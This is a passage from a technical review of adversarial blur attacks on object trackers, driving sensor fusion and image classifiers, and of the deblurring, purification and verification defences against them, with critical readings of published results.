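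Equal ratios and equal weights produce the ordinary blur of a steady movement, and the attacker changes both. In ABBA, all the pixels of the object share one set of weights, but here every pixel has its own 33 values, or about two million for a region of 256 by 256 pixels. The flow limits what the attacker can change, because where nothing moves, all 17 pictures are the same and reweighting them has no effect.

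The attack simulates an exposure that lasts for the whole interval between the two frames. In daylight, a video camera's shutter is usually open for a much shorter time, so even the unoptimised blur is longer than the camera would record.

ABA misleads the tracker using the tracker's response map, which scores every possible position of the object. The attack finds the highest-scoring position outside the object and picks the ratios and weights that push the map towards a single peak there.

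### An iterative attack and a faster one

The iterative version, OP-ABA, starts from ordinary blur and takes ten gradient steps. It needs 662 milliseconds per attacked frame against the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++, a widely used tracker. Guo and colleagues therefore attacked only every fifth frame, which still slowed the tracker from 70 frames a second to 6.8. Attacking every frame would slow it to about 1.5.

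The one-step version, OS-ABA, does the optimisation in advance by training a network, JAMANet, to predict the ratios and weights from the 17 evenly spaced pictures. The training loss combines the attack's goal with a small penalty for unequal accumulation weights. Training took about nine hours on one graphics card. OS-ABA then needs 43 milliseconds per frame and blurs every frame, at 17.6 frames a second. It is 15 times as fast as OP-ABA per attacked frame, but too slow for video at 30 frames a second on the hardware tested.

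The table shows precision, the percentage of frames in which the tracker places the object's centre close enough to its true position. The attacks on both versions of SiamRPN++ used each version's own gradients. OTB100 and LaSOT are general tracking datasets with 100 and 280 videos, respectively. UAV123 has 123 videos filmed from drones.

| Videos | Network in the tracker | No attack | OP-ABA | OS-ABA |
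|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | ResNet-50 | 87.8 | 46.1 | 55.3 |
| OTB100 | MobileNetV2 | 86.4 | 36.8 | 49.1 |
| UAV123 | ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| UAV123 | MobileNetV2 | 80.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| LaSOT | ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 20.3 | 22.2 |
| LaSOT | MobileNetV2 | 44.6 | 14.9 | 22.1 |

Blurring one frame in five with OP-ABA lowered precision on OTB100 by 42 to 50 points and did more harm than blurring every frame with OS-ABA. This suggests that errors persist through the unblurred frames.

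If the narrow search around the last estimate is the cause, a tracker that can search the whole picture should recover more easily. Guo and colleagues tested this with images made to attack SiamRPN++. The tracker DiMP lost 6.6 points of precision on them, and a long-term version of DiMP with whole-picture search lost 4.6. This is consistent with the explanation, but the difference is small and could also come from the different way the long-term version updates itself.

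VOT2018 is a set of 60 videos whose rules restart the tracker whenever it loses the object. OP-ABA still reduced the ResNet-50 version's overall score there from 0.415 to 0.040, so persistence isn't the whole explanation.

### Which part of the blur does the damage?

Ordinary blur, with equal ratios and weights, reduced the ResNet-50 tracker's precision on OTB100 only from 87.8 to 86.2, so nearly all the damage comes from the values the attacker chooses. Guo and colleagues measured the following precision when they let the attack choose only some of these values.

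| What the attack chooses | OP-ABA | OS-ABA |
|---|---|---|
| Motion ratios only | 67.6 | 80.8 |
| Accumulation weights only | 53.4 | 58.3 |
| Both | 46.1 | 55.3 |

The accumulation weights contribute most to the attack's strength, as the weights did in ABBA, but Guo and colleagues found that tuning them left visible artefacts. These make the result look less like blur than the other parts of the attack do.

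The published settings suggest that this part may work much like noise. Each accumulation weight starts at 1/17, or 0.0588, and ten steps of 0.0002 can change it by at most 0.002. If the weights still sum to 1, no pixel can change by more than about 4 brightness levels out of 255. If the code doesn't restore the sum, a white pixel can change by almost 9. A noise attack also makes small, independent changes to each pixel. The step size could be a misprint, but a larger one would only let neighbouring pixels differ more. Forcing neighbouring pixels to share their weights, as ABBA does, would show how much of the damage remains when the blur is one that a moving object could produce.

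Choosing only the motion ratios is more physically realistic, because it varies the speed along the real path. Under OP-ABA, this lowered the tracker's score by 20 points. That drop may still be larger than a real scene would produce, because the attack lets each pixel speed up and slow down independently.

OS-ABA may also produce negative weights, although a camera can't record a negative share of an exposure. JAMANet's raw corrections to the weights can lie between −1 and 1, and the published procedure makes the weights sum to 1 by resetting one weight at each pixel. Only a mild penalty in training discourages negative weights.

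Guo and colleagues judged OS-ABA's pictures more realistic than OP-ABA's, but they report a better BRISQUE score for OP-ABA (21.4) than for OS-ABA (22.9). Lower scores indicate more natural images. Clean frames scored 20.2 and the two noise attacks in the comparison scored 24.8 and 33.6, so both blurs look more natural than the noise by this measure.

### Transfer to other trackers

The high transferability claimed in the abstract holds only in comparison with the noise attacks. Blurs made for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 reduced that tracker's precision by 32.5 to 41.7 points, but reduced the precision of four other trackers by only 0.2 to 12.3 points. DiMP lost up to 10.7 points, compared with 3.4 and 2.0 under the two noise attacks. The smallest losses, 0.2 and 2.5 points, were on SiamRPN++ with MobileNetV2, which might have seemed the easiest target because it is the same tracker with a different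 network.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary blur only on the ResNet-50 version. The other trackers may be more sensitive to ordinary blur, and if so, some of their losses are not caused by the optimisation.

These trackers date from 2020 or earlier. Many newer ones use transformers, networks that let each part of a picture draw on information from every other part. Two papers, neither about blur, give mixed evidence on whether transformer trackers resist attacks better. Nokabadi and Pequignot (2024), in *TrackPGD*, call them resilient to black-box attacks, which don't use the model's gradients. *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (2024) found that their performance dropped more than that of older trackers under the same attacks.

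ABA may not apply directly to some newer trackers, because they don't expose the kind of output it needs. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (2024) presents a noise attack that avoids this problem by using only one box predicted by the tracker. An attacker could probably use the same objective to choose a blur.

### The kernel of a vibrating camera

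ABA requires access to the video stream. An attacker outside the system might instead disturb the camera's stabiliser with sound, as in *Poltergeist*. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* simulates this for multi-object trackers, and models the camera's movement as a sine wave:

$$d(t) = a\sin(\omega t).$$

Here $d$ is the displacement of the image at time $t$, $a$ is the greatest displacement and $\omega$ sets the frequency. At position $x$ the image moves at a speed of $\omega\sqrt{a^2-x^2}$, which falls to zero at both ends of its swing. The time it spends on a short stretch is the length of the stretch divided by the speed, so the stretches near the ends collect the most light. After scaling so that the total is 1, the kernel is

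$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{a^2-x^2}}, \qquad -a < x < a.$$

The two ends of the kernel, each 5% of its width, together receive 29% of the light, while the middle 10% receives 6%. A bright point therefore becomes two bright dots with a faint line between them.

The formula no longer contains the frequency, because a faster vibration passes each position more often but spends less time there on each pass. An exposure covers hundreds of full swings, so an incomplete one at the end hardly matters and the simulation needs to cover only one full swing.

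It does so with ten equally spaced moments, each with a weight of 0.1. Taken from the start of a swing, they fall at these positions:

| Position, as a multiple of $a$ | −0.95 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The image passes each position twice, so ten moments give only five different pictures. These have equal weight, so the U shape appears only in their spacing, which is closer near the ends. This is a good approximation for a small vibration. At the largest displacement the simulation allows, about 50 pixels in high-definition video, the frame would show five copies 18 to 29 pixels apart, where a real camera would record a continuous smear.

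The attack optimises the vibration's horizontal and vertical size and its phase, the point in the swing where sampling starts. Phase should make no difference to a real camera after hundreds of swings. But in the simulation, starting 18 degrees later produces six copies in new positions with unequal weights, so the optimiser can exploit the sampling. Taking more samples would prevent this.

### Trackers that lose people's identities

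FADE attacks five trackers that carry a query from frame to frame for each object. A query is a list of numbers that encodes the object's appearance and movement. The attack has two alternative goals, memory corruption and flooding. Memory corruption makes each object's query as different as possible from its query in the previous frame, so that the tracker can't connect them. Flooding creates convincing false objects that use up the limited number of queries.

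For either goal, the attacker can alter the video with pixel noise, simulated vibration blur, or coloured stripes that imitate electromagnetic interference. The headline drop of about 30 points comes from the noise. The table shows, separately for noise and blur, how many HOTA points each tracker lost under whichever of the two goals did more harm. HOTA is a score out of 100 that combines how well a tracker finds objects and how well it keeps their identities. MOT17 and MOT20 are collections of street videos, with about 21 people per frame in MOT17 and about 150 in MOT20.

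| Tracker | MOT17, blur | MOT17, noise | MOT20, blur | MOT20, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 13.5 | 12.7 | 18.9 | 14.7 |
| MOTRv2 | 7.5 | 20.7 | 5.8 | 29.9 |
| MeMOTR | 10.8 | 25.9 | 10.4 | 31.9 |
| Samba | 14.0 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| CO-MOT | 7.4 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 30.9 |

Blur did less harm than noise to every tracker except MOTR, although the blur lasted three frames at a time and the noise only one. This is unsurprising, since the blur has three adjustable numbers and the noise has several for every pixel.

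MOTR's largest drop came mostly from losing track of people's identities. On MOT20, the blur reduced its score for keeping identities from 75.9 to 39.7, but its score for finding people only from 40.6 to 34.1. In one example, the blur appeared around the tenth frame, and MOTR still hadn't recovered the original identities 15 frames later (half a second at 30 frames a second), well after the picture had become sharp again.

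*Out of Sight, Out of Track* attributes MOTR's greater loss on MOT20 to crowding and concludes that these attacks work better in dense scenes, but the other results don't support this. Under blur with memory corruption, three of the five trackers lost fewer points on MOT20 than on MOT17, and under blur with flooding, all five did.

The experiments also can't show how much the optimisation contributes, because they don't include unoptimised vibration of the same size. On a sample of MOT17, MOTR's score fell from 52.0 before the attack to 49.6 after ten optimisation steps and 39.9 after a hundred, but the search starts from the smallest permitted vibration, so the later steps may only have made the blur larger. Comparing the result with vibration in random directions at the final size would show how much the choice of direction matters.

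The experimenters simulated all of the blur. They took the limits on the vibration from earlier measurements on phones but didn't attack a real camera, which they list as a limitation. The optimisation takes about three seconds per frame on one graphics card, roughly 90 times too long for live video, so an attacker would have to prepare the vibration in advance. The published test of whether attacks carry over to other trackers used FADE's noise version.

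### Does radar help when the camera is blurred?

Ji and colleagues suggested checking a car's camera detections against its radar, which blur can't affect. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tests five existing networks that combine the two sensors, using recorded scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. Two of the networks, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate distances.

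The experimenters applied Gaussian, median and bilateral blur, as well as vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur, each at three preset strengths. They did not optimise any parameters, so the study measures corruption robustness. They blurred only the front-camera images and left the radar data unchanged.

The table gives detection accuracy as mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The motion blur kernels were 20, 50 and 80 pixels long, and the Gaussian blur kernels were 15, 45 and 75 pixels wide.

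| Detector and blur | None | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, vertical motion | 0.363 | 0.290 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| RADIANT, Gaussian | 0.363 | 0.336 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| CRN, vertical motion | 0.473 | 0.407 | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| CRN, Gaussian | 0.473 | 0.442 | 0.362 | 0.353 |

The strongest settings reduced both detectors' accuracy by about a quarter. The detectors probably kept the rest more because of the sharp images from the other cameras than because of radar. Cars in nuScenes have six cameras, and only the front one was blurred. Accuracy also levels off at almost the same value under most of the blurs, at about 0.27 for RADIANT and 0.35 for CRN. This would happen if the detectors had lost nearly everything in the front view and nothing elsewhere, which would mean that radar compensated for very little of the blur.

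This is an inference, because the study has no run with the camera or the radar switched off and doesn't score the front view separately. Its radar tests support the inference, though. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced RADIANT's accuracy only from 0.380 to 0.370 and CRN's from 0.575 to 0.559. (These starting values are higher than those in the blur tests, and the study doesn't explain the difference.) The detectors therefore probably don't rely much on radar, and the experimenters reach a similar conclusion. In many such systems, the network proposes objects from the camera images and then keeps only the radar points that match a proposal, so radar can't easily restore an object that the camera has missed.

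Blur affected distance estimates more. Weak vertical blur raised the mean error of one network, Cam&mmWave, from 2.0 to 7.2, presumably in metres, and strong vertical blur raised it to 10.4. The error of RC-PDA, which first spreads the sparse radar readings over the image, rose from 0.8 to 2.3. This smaller increase may come from better use of radar, but the networks differ in too many other ways to tell.

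The direction of the blur mattered a lot for DORN, the third of these networks. With an 80-pixel kernel, its error rose from 2.4 to 10.3 under vertical blur but only to 5.4 under horizontal. An attacker would therefore do much better by choosing the direction than by shaking the camera at random, even without using gradients.

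## Can adversarial blur be removed before the image is classified?

A defender can leave the classifier unchanged and try to restore the sharp image before classifying it. Researchers have tried two methods on adversarial blur. A deblurring network turns a blurred image into a sharp one in a single pass. Purification uses a generative model, which has learned what images normally look like, to find a likely original.

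### Many sharp pictures fit one blurred picture

An attacker won't disclose the blur kernel, so the defender has to deblur the image without it. This is called blind deblurring, as opposed to non-blind deblurring, which uses a known kernel.

Even non-blind deblurring can fail. The three-pixel average turned the stripes 9, 0, 0 into a flat grey that doesn't show where the stripes were. The five-pixel average cut their contrast to a fifth and swapped light and dark. Multiplying the contrast by −5 restores the stripes but makes any noise in the picture five times as strong. *Blind Image Deblurring*, a 2022 review, gives this amplification of noise in fine detail as a reason deblurring is hard even with a known kernel.

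A wrong guess at the kernel can do more harm than leaving the blur alone. Suppose the program mistakes the five-pixel average for a seven-pixel one. A seven-pixel average shrinks the contrast to a seventh without swapping light and dark, so the program multiplies the contrast by 7. It gets −5.4, 7.2, 7.2 where the original had 9, 0, 0, which leaves strong stripes in the wrong places.

If the kernel is unknown, infinitely many pairs of picture and kernel explain the same blurred picture. One such pair is the blurred picture itself and the identity kernel, which changes nothing. *Fast and easy blind deblurring using an inverse filter and PROBE* (2017) points out that, under common assumptions about natural images, searching for the picture and kernel together favours this useless answer. *Blind Deconvolution of Binary and Pattern Images with Pixel Intensity Constraints* (2026) therefore calls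 for prior knowledge about both. In tests on photographs of faces, *Unsupervised Imaging Inverse Problems with Diffusion Distribution Matching* (2025) found a large performance gap between blind methods and non-blind ones, which are given the kernel, even when the test faces resembled the training ones.

### Networks that learn from evenly weighted blur

A deblurring network gets its prior knowledge from pairs of blurred and sharp pictures. In *Motion Deblurring in the Wild*, Noroozi and colleagues (2017) made these pairs by filming at 240 frames a second, averaging between 7 and 23 neighbouring frames for the blurred picture, and using the middle frame as the sharp one. Every frame has the same weight in the average, but the kernels aren't perfectly even along the path because the camera's speed can vary.

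ABBA's weights can vary much more abruptly, which changes how a blurred edge looks. Equal weights at three positions turn the edge 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 into the ramp 0, 0, 3, 6, 9, 9. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 turn it into 0, 0, 4.5, 4.5, 9, 9, the same values as a sharp photograph of a grey strip between a black area and a white one. A network that has learned to turn ramps back into edges cannot be expected to remove the strip.

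Deblurring networks often fail on blur unlike that in their training pictures, even without an attacker. *Assessing the Role of Datasets in the Generalization of Motion Deblurring Methods* (2022) calls this kernel overfitting and found that the networks that did best on GoPro, a standard collection of averaged video frames, lost their lead on three collections of real photographs. More recently, *Toward Generalizable Deblurring* (2026) reports severe failures of current methods outside their training data, and *GS-RealBlur* (2026) found large drops in performance when networks trained on one collection of real blur were tested on another.

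### DeblurGAN-v2 against ABBA

Guo and colleagues tested DeblurGAN-v2, a deblurring network trained on ordinary motion blur, on images from ABBA and from NormalBlur, the version of ABBA with equal weights. They generated the images using Inception-v3's gradients, deblurred them and then classified them. They also retrained the deblurrer on ABBA images and repeated the test. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent.

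| Attack and classifier | No deblurring | DeblurGAN-v2 | Retrained on ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, Inception-v3 | 65.3 | 31.4 | 22.9 |
| ABBA, Inception-v4 | 31.1 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| ABBA, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 30.0 | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| NormalBlur, Inception-v3 | 36.4 | 15.2 | 26.4 |
| NormalBlur, Inception-v4 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 18.1 |
| NormalBlur, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 18.5 | 4.7 | 13.7 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that ABBA's tuned weights make its blur harder to remove. On Inception-v3, the original deblurrer removed 52% of ABBA's success and 58% of NormalBlur's, a small difference. The evidence is stronger on the other two classifiers, where it removed 22% and 39% of ABBA's success but 52% and 75% of NormalBlur's.

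Deblurring mainly removed the part of ABBA's success that was specific to its target model, Inception-v3. Before deblurring, ABBA's success rate was 34 percentage points higher on Inception-v3 than on Inception-v4. Deblurring reduced the gap to 7 points, and the retrained deblurrer reduced it to less than half a point. This is likely because ABBA tuned its blur closely to Inception-v3, and processing the picture disturbed that fit without restoring all the lost detail. Other processing, such as slight resizing, might disturb it too, but the experiment did not include such a control.

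Retraining the deblurring network made it more effective against ABBA but less effective against NormalBlur. On Inception-v3, ABBA's success rate fell by a further 8.5 points, while NormalBlur's rose by 11.2. On the other two classifiers, ABBA's fell by less than 2 points and NormalBlur's rose by 8 to 9. Guo and colleagues call retraining a promising direction, but their table implies that if both blurs were equally common, it would raise the average success rate on all three classifiers, by about 1 point on Inception-v3 and 3 to 4 on the others.

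Retraining on a mixture of ABBA images and ordinary blur might avoid the trade-off. Guo and colleagues don't say whether their retraining set included ordinary blur, and they don't report how either deblurrer affects sharp pictures, which a deployed system would also process.

As the blur lengthened, with kernel sizes rising from 15 to 35, DeblurGAN-v2 removed a smaller share of ABBA's success, but it usually removed more than half of NormalBlur's. The difference between the two blurs was much smaller with the older DeblurGAN.

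### An attacker who knows about the deblurrer

In all these tests the attacker optimised the blur against the classifier alone. A deblurring network $G$ is differentiable, so an attacker who knows about it can include it in the search:

$$\max_{\varepsilon \in \Omega}\; \mathcal{L}\big(c(G(f(x,\varepsilon))),\, y\big).$$

An attacker who knows that images will be deblurred can optimise for a blur that still fools the classifier afterwards. The published success rates of 31.4% and 22.9% therefore apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

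Deblurring networks can also be attacked themselves. *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* (2022) found them highly susceptible to adversarial changes and demonstrated a targeted attack on DeblurGAN-v2, among others. *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (2023) trained two newer deblurrers, Restormer and NAFNet, on adversarial noise. On unattacked GoPro pictures, this training lowered Restormer's PSNR from 31.99 to 30.25 dB (about 50% more mean squared error) and NAFNet's from 32.87 to 29.91 dB (about double the error).

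No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test a modern deblurrer against adversarial blur. Better deblurring scores don't show that a deblurrer would help a classifier, because a picture that looks better isn't always easier to recognise. In *Restore What Matters* (2026), a study of face recognition, restoring degraded images improved one of three recognition measures by 0.9 points and worsened the other two by 0.7 and 0.4. The test of the deblurrer IFAN on AdvBokeh images measured only picture quality, so it doesn't show whether deblurring made the images easier to classify.

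### NAPPure: searching for the picture and the kernel together

Most recent purification methods use a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from pictures. DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds random noise to the attacked picture and then runs the diffusion model to remove it. The added noise has to be strong enough to mask the attacker's changes but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. This makes sense against adversarial noise, but blur removes detail and leaves no added pattern to mask, so the diffusion model has to supply what is missing. LM (likelihood maximisation) instead adjusts the attacked picture step by step to increase the probability that the diffusion model assigns to it.

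Nan and colleagues, who presented NAPPure at the ICCV conference in October 2025, add the blur to the search. Given an attacked picture $x^{\text{adv}}$, NAPPure looks for a sharp picture $x$ and a kernel $\varepsilon$ that together explain it:

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\big\|D(x+\sigma n;\sigma)-x\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\big\|x^{\text{adv}}-f(x,\varepsilon)\big\|_2^2.$$

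The first term measures how natural the candidate picture is. It adds noise $n$ of strength $\sigma$, removes it with the diffusion model's denoiser $D$, and compares the result with the candidate. The second term penalises kernels that are far from the identity kernel $\varepsilon_0$, so that a picture without blur stays as it is. The third requires the candidate, blurred with the kernel, to reproduce the attacked picture. Without it, the search could produce a natural picture of something else. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights of the last two terms.

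The search proceeds as follows.

1. It starts with the attacked picture as the candidate and the identity kernel as the blur.
2. It adds noise to the candidate, denoises it, and adjusts the candidate to reduce the first and third terms.
3. It adjusts the kernel to reduce the second and third terms.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, 500 times in the main blur experiments, and passes the final candidate to the classifier.

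The search starts from the useless answer described above, a blurred picture paired with an estimate of no blur. The second and third terms are both zero there, so only the diffusion model can move the search away from it. Sanghvi, Chi and Chan (2023) argue in *Kernel Diffusion* that alternating between estimating the picture and the kernel tends to get stuck at poor solutions, and they estimate the kernel on its own instead. Nan and colleagues also found, in a test on geometrically distorted traffic signs, that too little weight on the third term gave over-smoothed pictures, so the diffusion model evidently doesn't always favour sharper pictures.

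NAPPure has one advantage over DeblurGAN-v2 because its kernel term does not assume an even streak. Other diffusion methods learn what kernels look like. *Plug-and-Play Posterior Sampling for Blind Inverse Problems* (2025), for instance, trains a second diffusion model on 100,000 generated Gaussian and motion kernels, and such a model might treat an attacker's unusual kernel weights as improbable. In the paper's comparison on 100 faces, some rival diffusion methods produced sharp pictures that were less faithful to the originals, and sharpness does not help a classifier if the restored picture shows the wrong object.

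### How much accuracy does purification recover?

The table compares the methods' accuracy, in per cent, on clean images and under the 5 by 5 kernel attack described earlier. On ImageNet the kernel was 15 by 15. NAPPure-joint is a version that isn't given the type of attack, which could be blur, an occluding patch, distortion or noise.

| Images and defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, none | 95.1 | 57.4 |
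| GTSRB, DiffPure | 89.3 | 61.5 |
| GTSRB, LM | 93.2 | 53.3 |
| GTSRB, NAPPure | 94.5 | 86.9 |
| GTSRB, NAPPure-joint | 93.8 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.7 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.3 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-10, LM | 85.0 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10, NAPPure | 91.9 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10, NAPPure-joint | 87.3 | 60.5 |
| ImageNet, none | 75.8 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 69.9 | 20.8 |
| ImageNet, LM | 68.0 | 12.1 |
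| ImageNet, NAPPure | 69.1 | 21.5 |

Searching for the kernel helps most on traffic signs, where NAPPure beats the better of the other two purifiers by 25 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than a point. On CIFAR-10 it leads by 6 points, and the other two, which ignore blur, recover about 50 of the 87 points lost to the attack. On ImageNet it leads by 0.7 points, which is too small to be meaningful with 512 test images. (DiffPure's figure there, 20.83%, isn't a whole number of images out of 512, so it may come from a different number.) The lead of about 8 points over DiffPure that Nan and colleagues report on ImageNet is an average over four kinds of attack, and on blur the two are equal.

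They suggest that the method does best on GTSRB because traffic signs depend on clear outlines. The dataset also has only 43 sign designs, so a diffusion model trained on it can predict the sharp picture almost exactly. Photographs of a thousand kinds of object allow far more possible sharp pictures.

The ImageNet attack was also harsher. It could change each kernel weight by up to 0.025, the same limit as for the small kernel, but each weight in a uniform 15 by 15 kernel is only 0.0044, much less than in the small kernel. Unless the implementation prevents it, many weights can become negative, and the result is no longer a blur. NAPPure also used only 100 steps on ImageNet. The low accuracy therefore may not apply to genuine blur on large photographs, but no published result shows that NAPPure works on them.

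In the GTSRB and CIFAR-10 tests, the images are only 32 pixels wide and the defender knows in advance that the attack is a blur. Without that knowledge, NAPPure-joint loses 11 points on GTSRB and does no better than LM on CIFAR-10. Nan and colleagues also chose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ separately for each kind of attack, by trying combinations on attacked validation images.

On GTSRB, they also kept NAPPure's kernel at 5 by 5 and attacked with a 3 by 3 kernel. Accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 86.9% when the sizes matched. They conclude that NAPPure works as long as the attacker's kernel isn't larger than the defender's. The result fits this, but a smaller kernel also does less damage, and they didn't test a larger attack kernel. A 5 by 5 kernel can't reproduce a 15-pixel streak, so a defender would need a kernel large enough for the longest blur expected and would have to search over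 many more weights.

NAPPure also assumes one kernel for the whole picture. ABBA blurs the object and the background differently, and defocus varies with depth, so NAPPure's $f$ would need a mask or a depth map to describe these blurs. For a real photograph, $f$ would also need to include the noise, clipping and gamma encoding that distinguish photographed blur from simulated blur.

This defence needs a lot of computation for live video, since each of the 500 steps runs the denoiser and computes a gradient. The published analysis reports the number of steps but not the running time, and it covers only occluding patches on traffic signs. In that test, accuracy rose from 72.3% with 200 steps to 74.2% with 500, but fell to 60.7% with 1,000, so a defender has to know how many steps to run.

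### How strong was the attack on the purifier?

A white-box attack on a purified classifier has to compute how a change in the blur affects the purified picture. For NAPPure, this means following gradients back through 500 steps, each with random noise, and averaging the gradients over several runs to reduce the effect of the noise. If the attack takes 100 steps and averages 20 runs at each, it needs a million purification steps per picture.

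BPDA, a common shortcut for attacking purifiers, runs the purifier normally but computes gradients through a simpler function, often one that returns the image unchanged. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most defence papers had treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. *ADBM* (2024) found earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and repeated them with full gradients and many random runs.

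Nan and colleagues write that they used APGD to generate white-box examples for each defence, but neither the paper nor its appendix explains how the gradients passed through the purifier. Their results give some reason to suspect that the attack was weak. Their version of DiffPure keeps 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a noise attack, whereas *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 46.8% for diffusion purification under full-gradient attacks. A weaker attack would produce a gap in this direction, but the two figures may come from different diffusion models and settings, so they aren't strictly comparable.

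An attack designed for the purifier can do far more damage. *TARO* (2026) tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with the kind of diffusion model that Nan and colleagues used, against an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes instead of fine noise. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0%. Two other diffusion-based purifiers kept 85% and 90% in the same test, so the attack doesn't defeat every such defence. Nobody appears to have tried a comparable attack on NAPPure, so its 86.9% on traffic signs is best read as an upper limit on its robust accuracy under this blur.

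## Can a classifier be proved robust to every blur of a given kind?

If one attack on a defence such as NAPPure fails, another may still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a stated set of blurs by proving that the classifier labels an image correctly under every blur in the set. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound.

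### Trying every blur

If there are only finitely many possible blurs, testing every blurred version of a picture proves whether the classifier is robust for that picture. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) applies this to averaging blurs. The width of a square kernel must be a whole number of pixels, so a picture 224 pixels wide allows only 223 kernel sizes, from 2 by 2 to 224 by 224.

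Uniform discs, the usual model of defocus, also form a finite set on a pixel grid, because the kernel changes only when the edge of the disc reaches another pixel. Radii up to 6 pixels give just 19 different kernels, including a single-pixel kernel that leaves the image unchanged. Testing all 19 would show whether a classifier is robust to every hard-edged disc in that range, but real lenses produce discs with softer edges.

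Once the kernel weights can vary continuously, there are infinitely many blurs and trying them all is impossible.

### A line from the sharp picture to the blurred one

A blurred picture is linear in its kernel weights, so mixing two kernels mixes the two resulting pictures in the same proportions. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use this to verify networks against camera shake, box blur (a uniform square average) and sharpening. Each kernel depends linearly on a parameter that sets its strength. For the three-pixel average, with strength $z$ between 0 and 1, the kernel is

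$$k(z) = (1-z)\,(0,1,0) + z\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac{z}{3},\; 1-\tfrac{2z}{3},\; \tfrac{z}{3}\right).$$

The weights are never negative and always sum to 1. This kernel turns the row 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 into 0, 0, $3z$, $9-3z$, 9, 9. As $z$ rises from 0 to 1, the picture moves along a straight line from the sharp row to the blurred one.

A network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for all inputs within given intervals. Most verifiers were designed for noise, where every pixel has its own interval. To use one for blur, the experimenter adds a linear layer before the classifier to turn $z$ into the blurred picture. The verifier's input is then one unknown number instead of thousands.

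This also keeps track of how the pixels change together. On the line, the third pixel lies between 0 and 3 and the fourth between 6 and 9. If each pixel had a separate interval, the proof would also have to cover 0, 0, 3, 9, 9, 9, which isn't on the line, and it might fail because of a picture this blur can't produce.

Checking the two ends of the line is not enough, because networks aren't linear. Suppose a tiny network gives the correct class the score

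$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - 7) - 0.4$$

and answers correctly when $s$ is above zero. Here $x_3$ and $x_4$ are the third and fourth pixels, and ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is 1.6 at both ends of the line and 0.6 in the middle. If the constant were 1.2 instead of 0.4, the network would be right about the sharp picture and the fully blurred one but wrong about the picture halfway between.

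With the constant at 0.4, a verifier could reach a proof as follows.

1. For $z$ between 0 and 1, each ReLU term lies between 0 and 2. The score is therefore at least −0.4, which proves nothing.
2. The verifier splits the interval at $z = 0.5$. In the lower half the second term is at least 0.5, and in the upper half the first term is.
3. The score is therefore at least 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof.

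Practical verifiers compute tighter bounds, and many can also split on whether a ReLU inside the network is active. They return a proof, a counterexample, or neither if time runs out.

### What the line leaves out

A picture halfway along the line is an equal mix of the sharp photograph and a copy blurred by the full-length streak. A camera would produce this if it stayed still for about half the exposure and then moved. Steady movement over a shorter distance gives a different kernel, so a proof for the line ending in a 15-pixel streak doesn't cover an ordinary 7-pixel streak.

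The certificate also does not cover ABBA's uneven weights. In the earlier example of an object at three positions, the score falls from +3 to +0.17 along the line from the sharp picture to the evenly weighted streak, so a verifier would certify the classifier for blurs on that line. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a score of −0.25, but the certificate is still correct because that blur is not on the line.

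*DeepCert* (2021), an earlier tool, combines testing with formal verification to check classifiers against blur, haze and contrast changes. Its experiments use traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

### How many pictures can a verifier certify?

In *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Duong, Le and colleagues (2026) built VeriS, which uses the same line for motion blur. They tested it on three image classifiers with 112,000 to 2.5 million parameters, at blur angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees and with several kernel sizes. Each range of strengths had 540 problems, and the verifier had 30 seconds for each problem.

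| Blur strength $z$ | Proved | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| 0 to 1 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

Over the full range, the classifiers are provably robust on 37% of the problems. Even if every unfinished problem turned out to be safe, the figure would be only 46%. An attack alone can't give both a lower and an upper bound.

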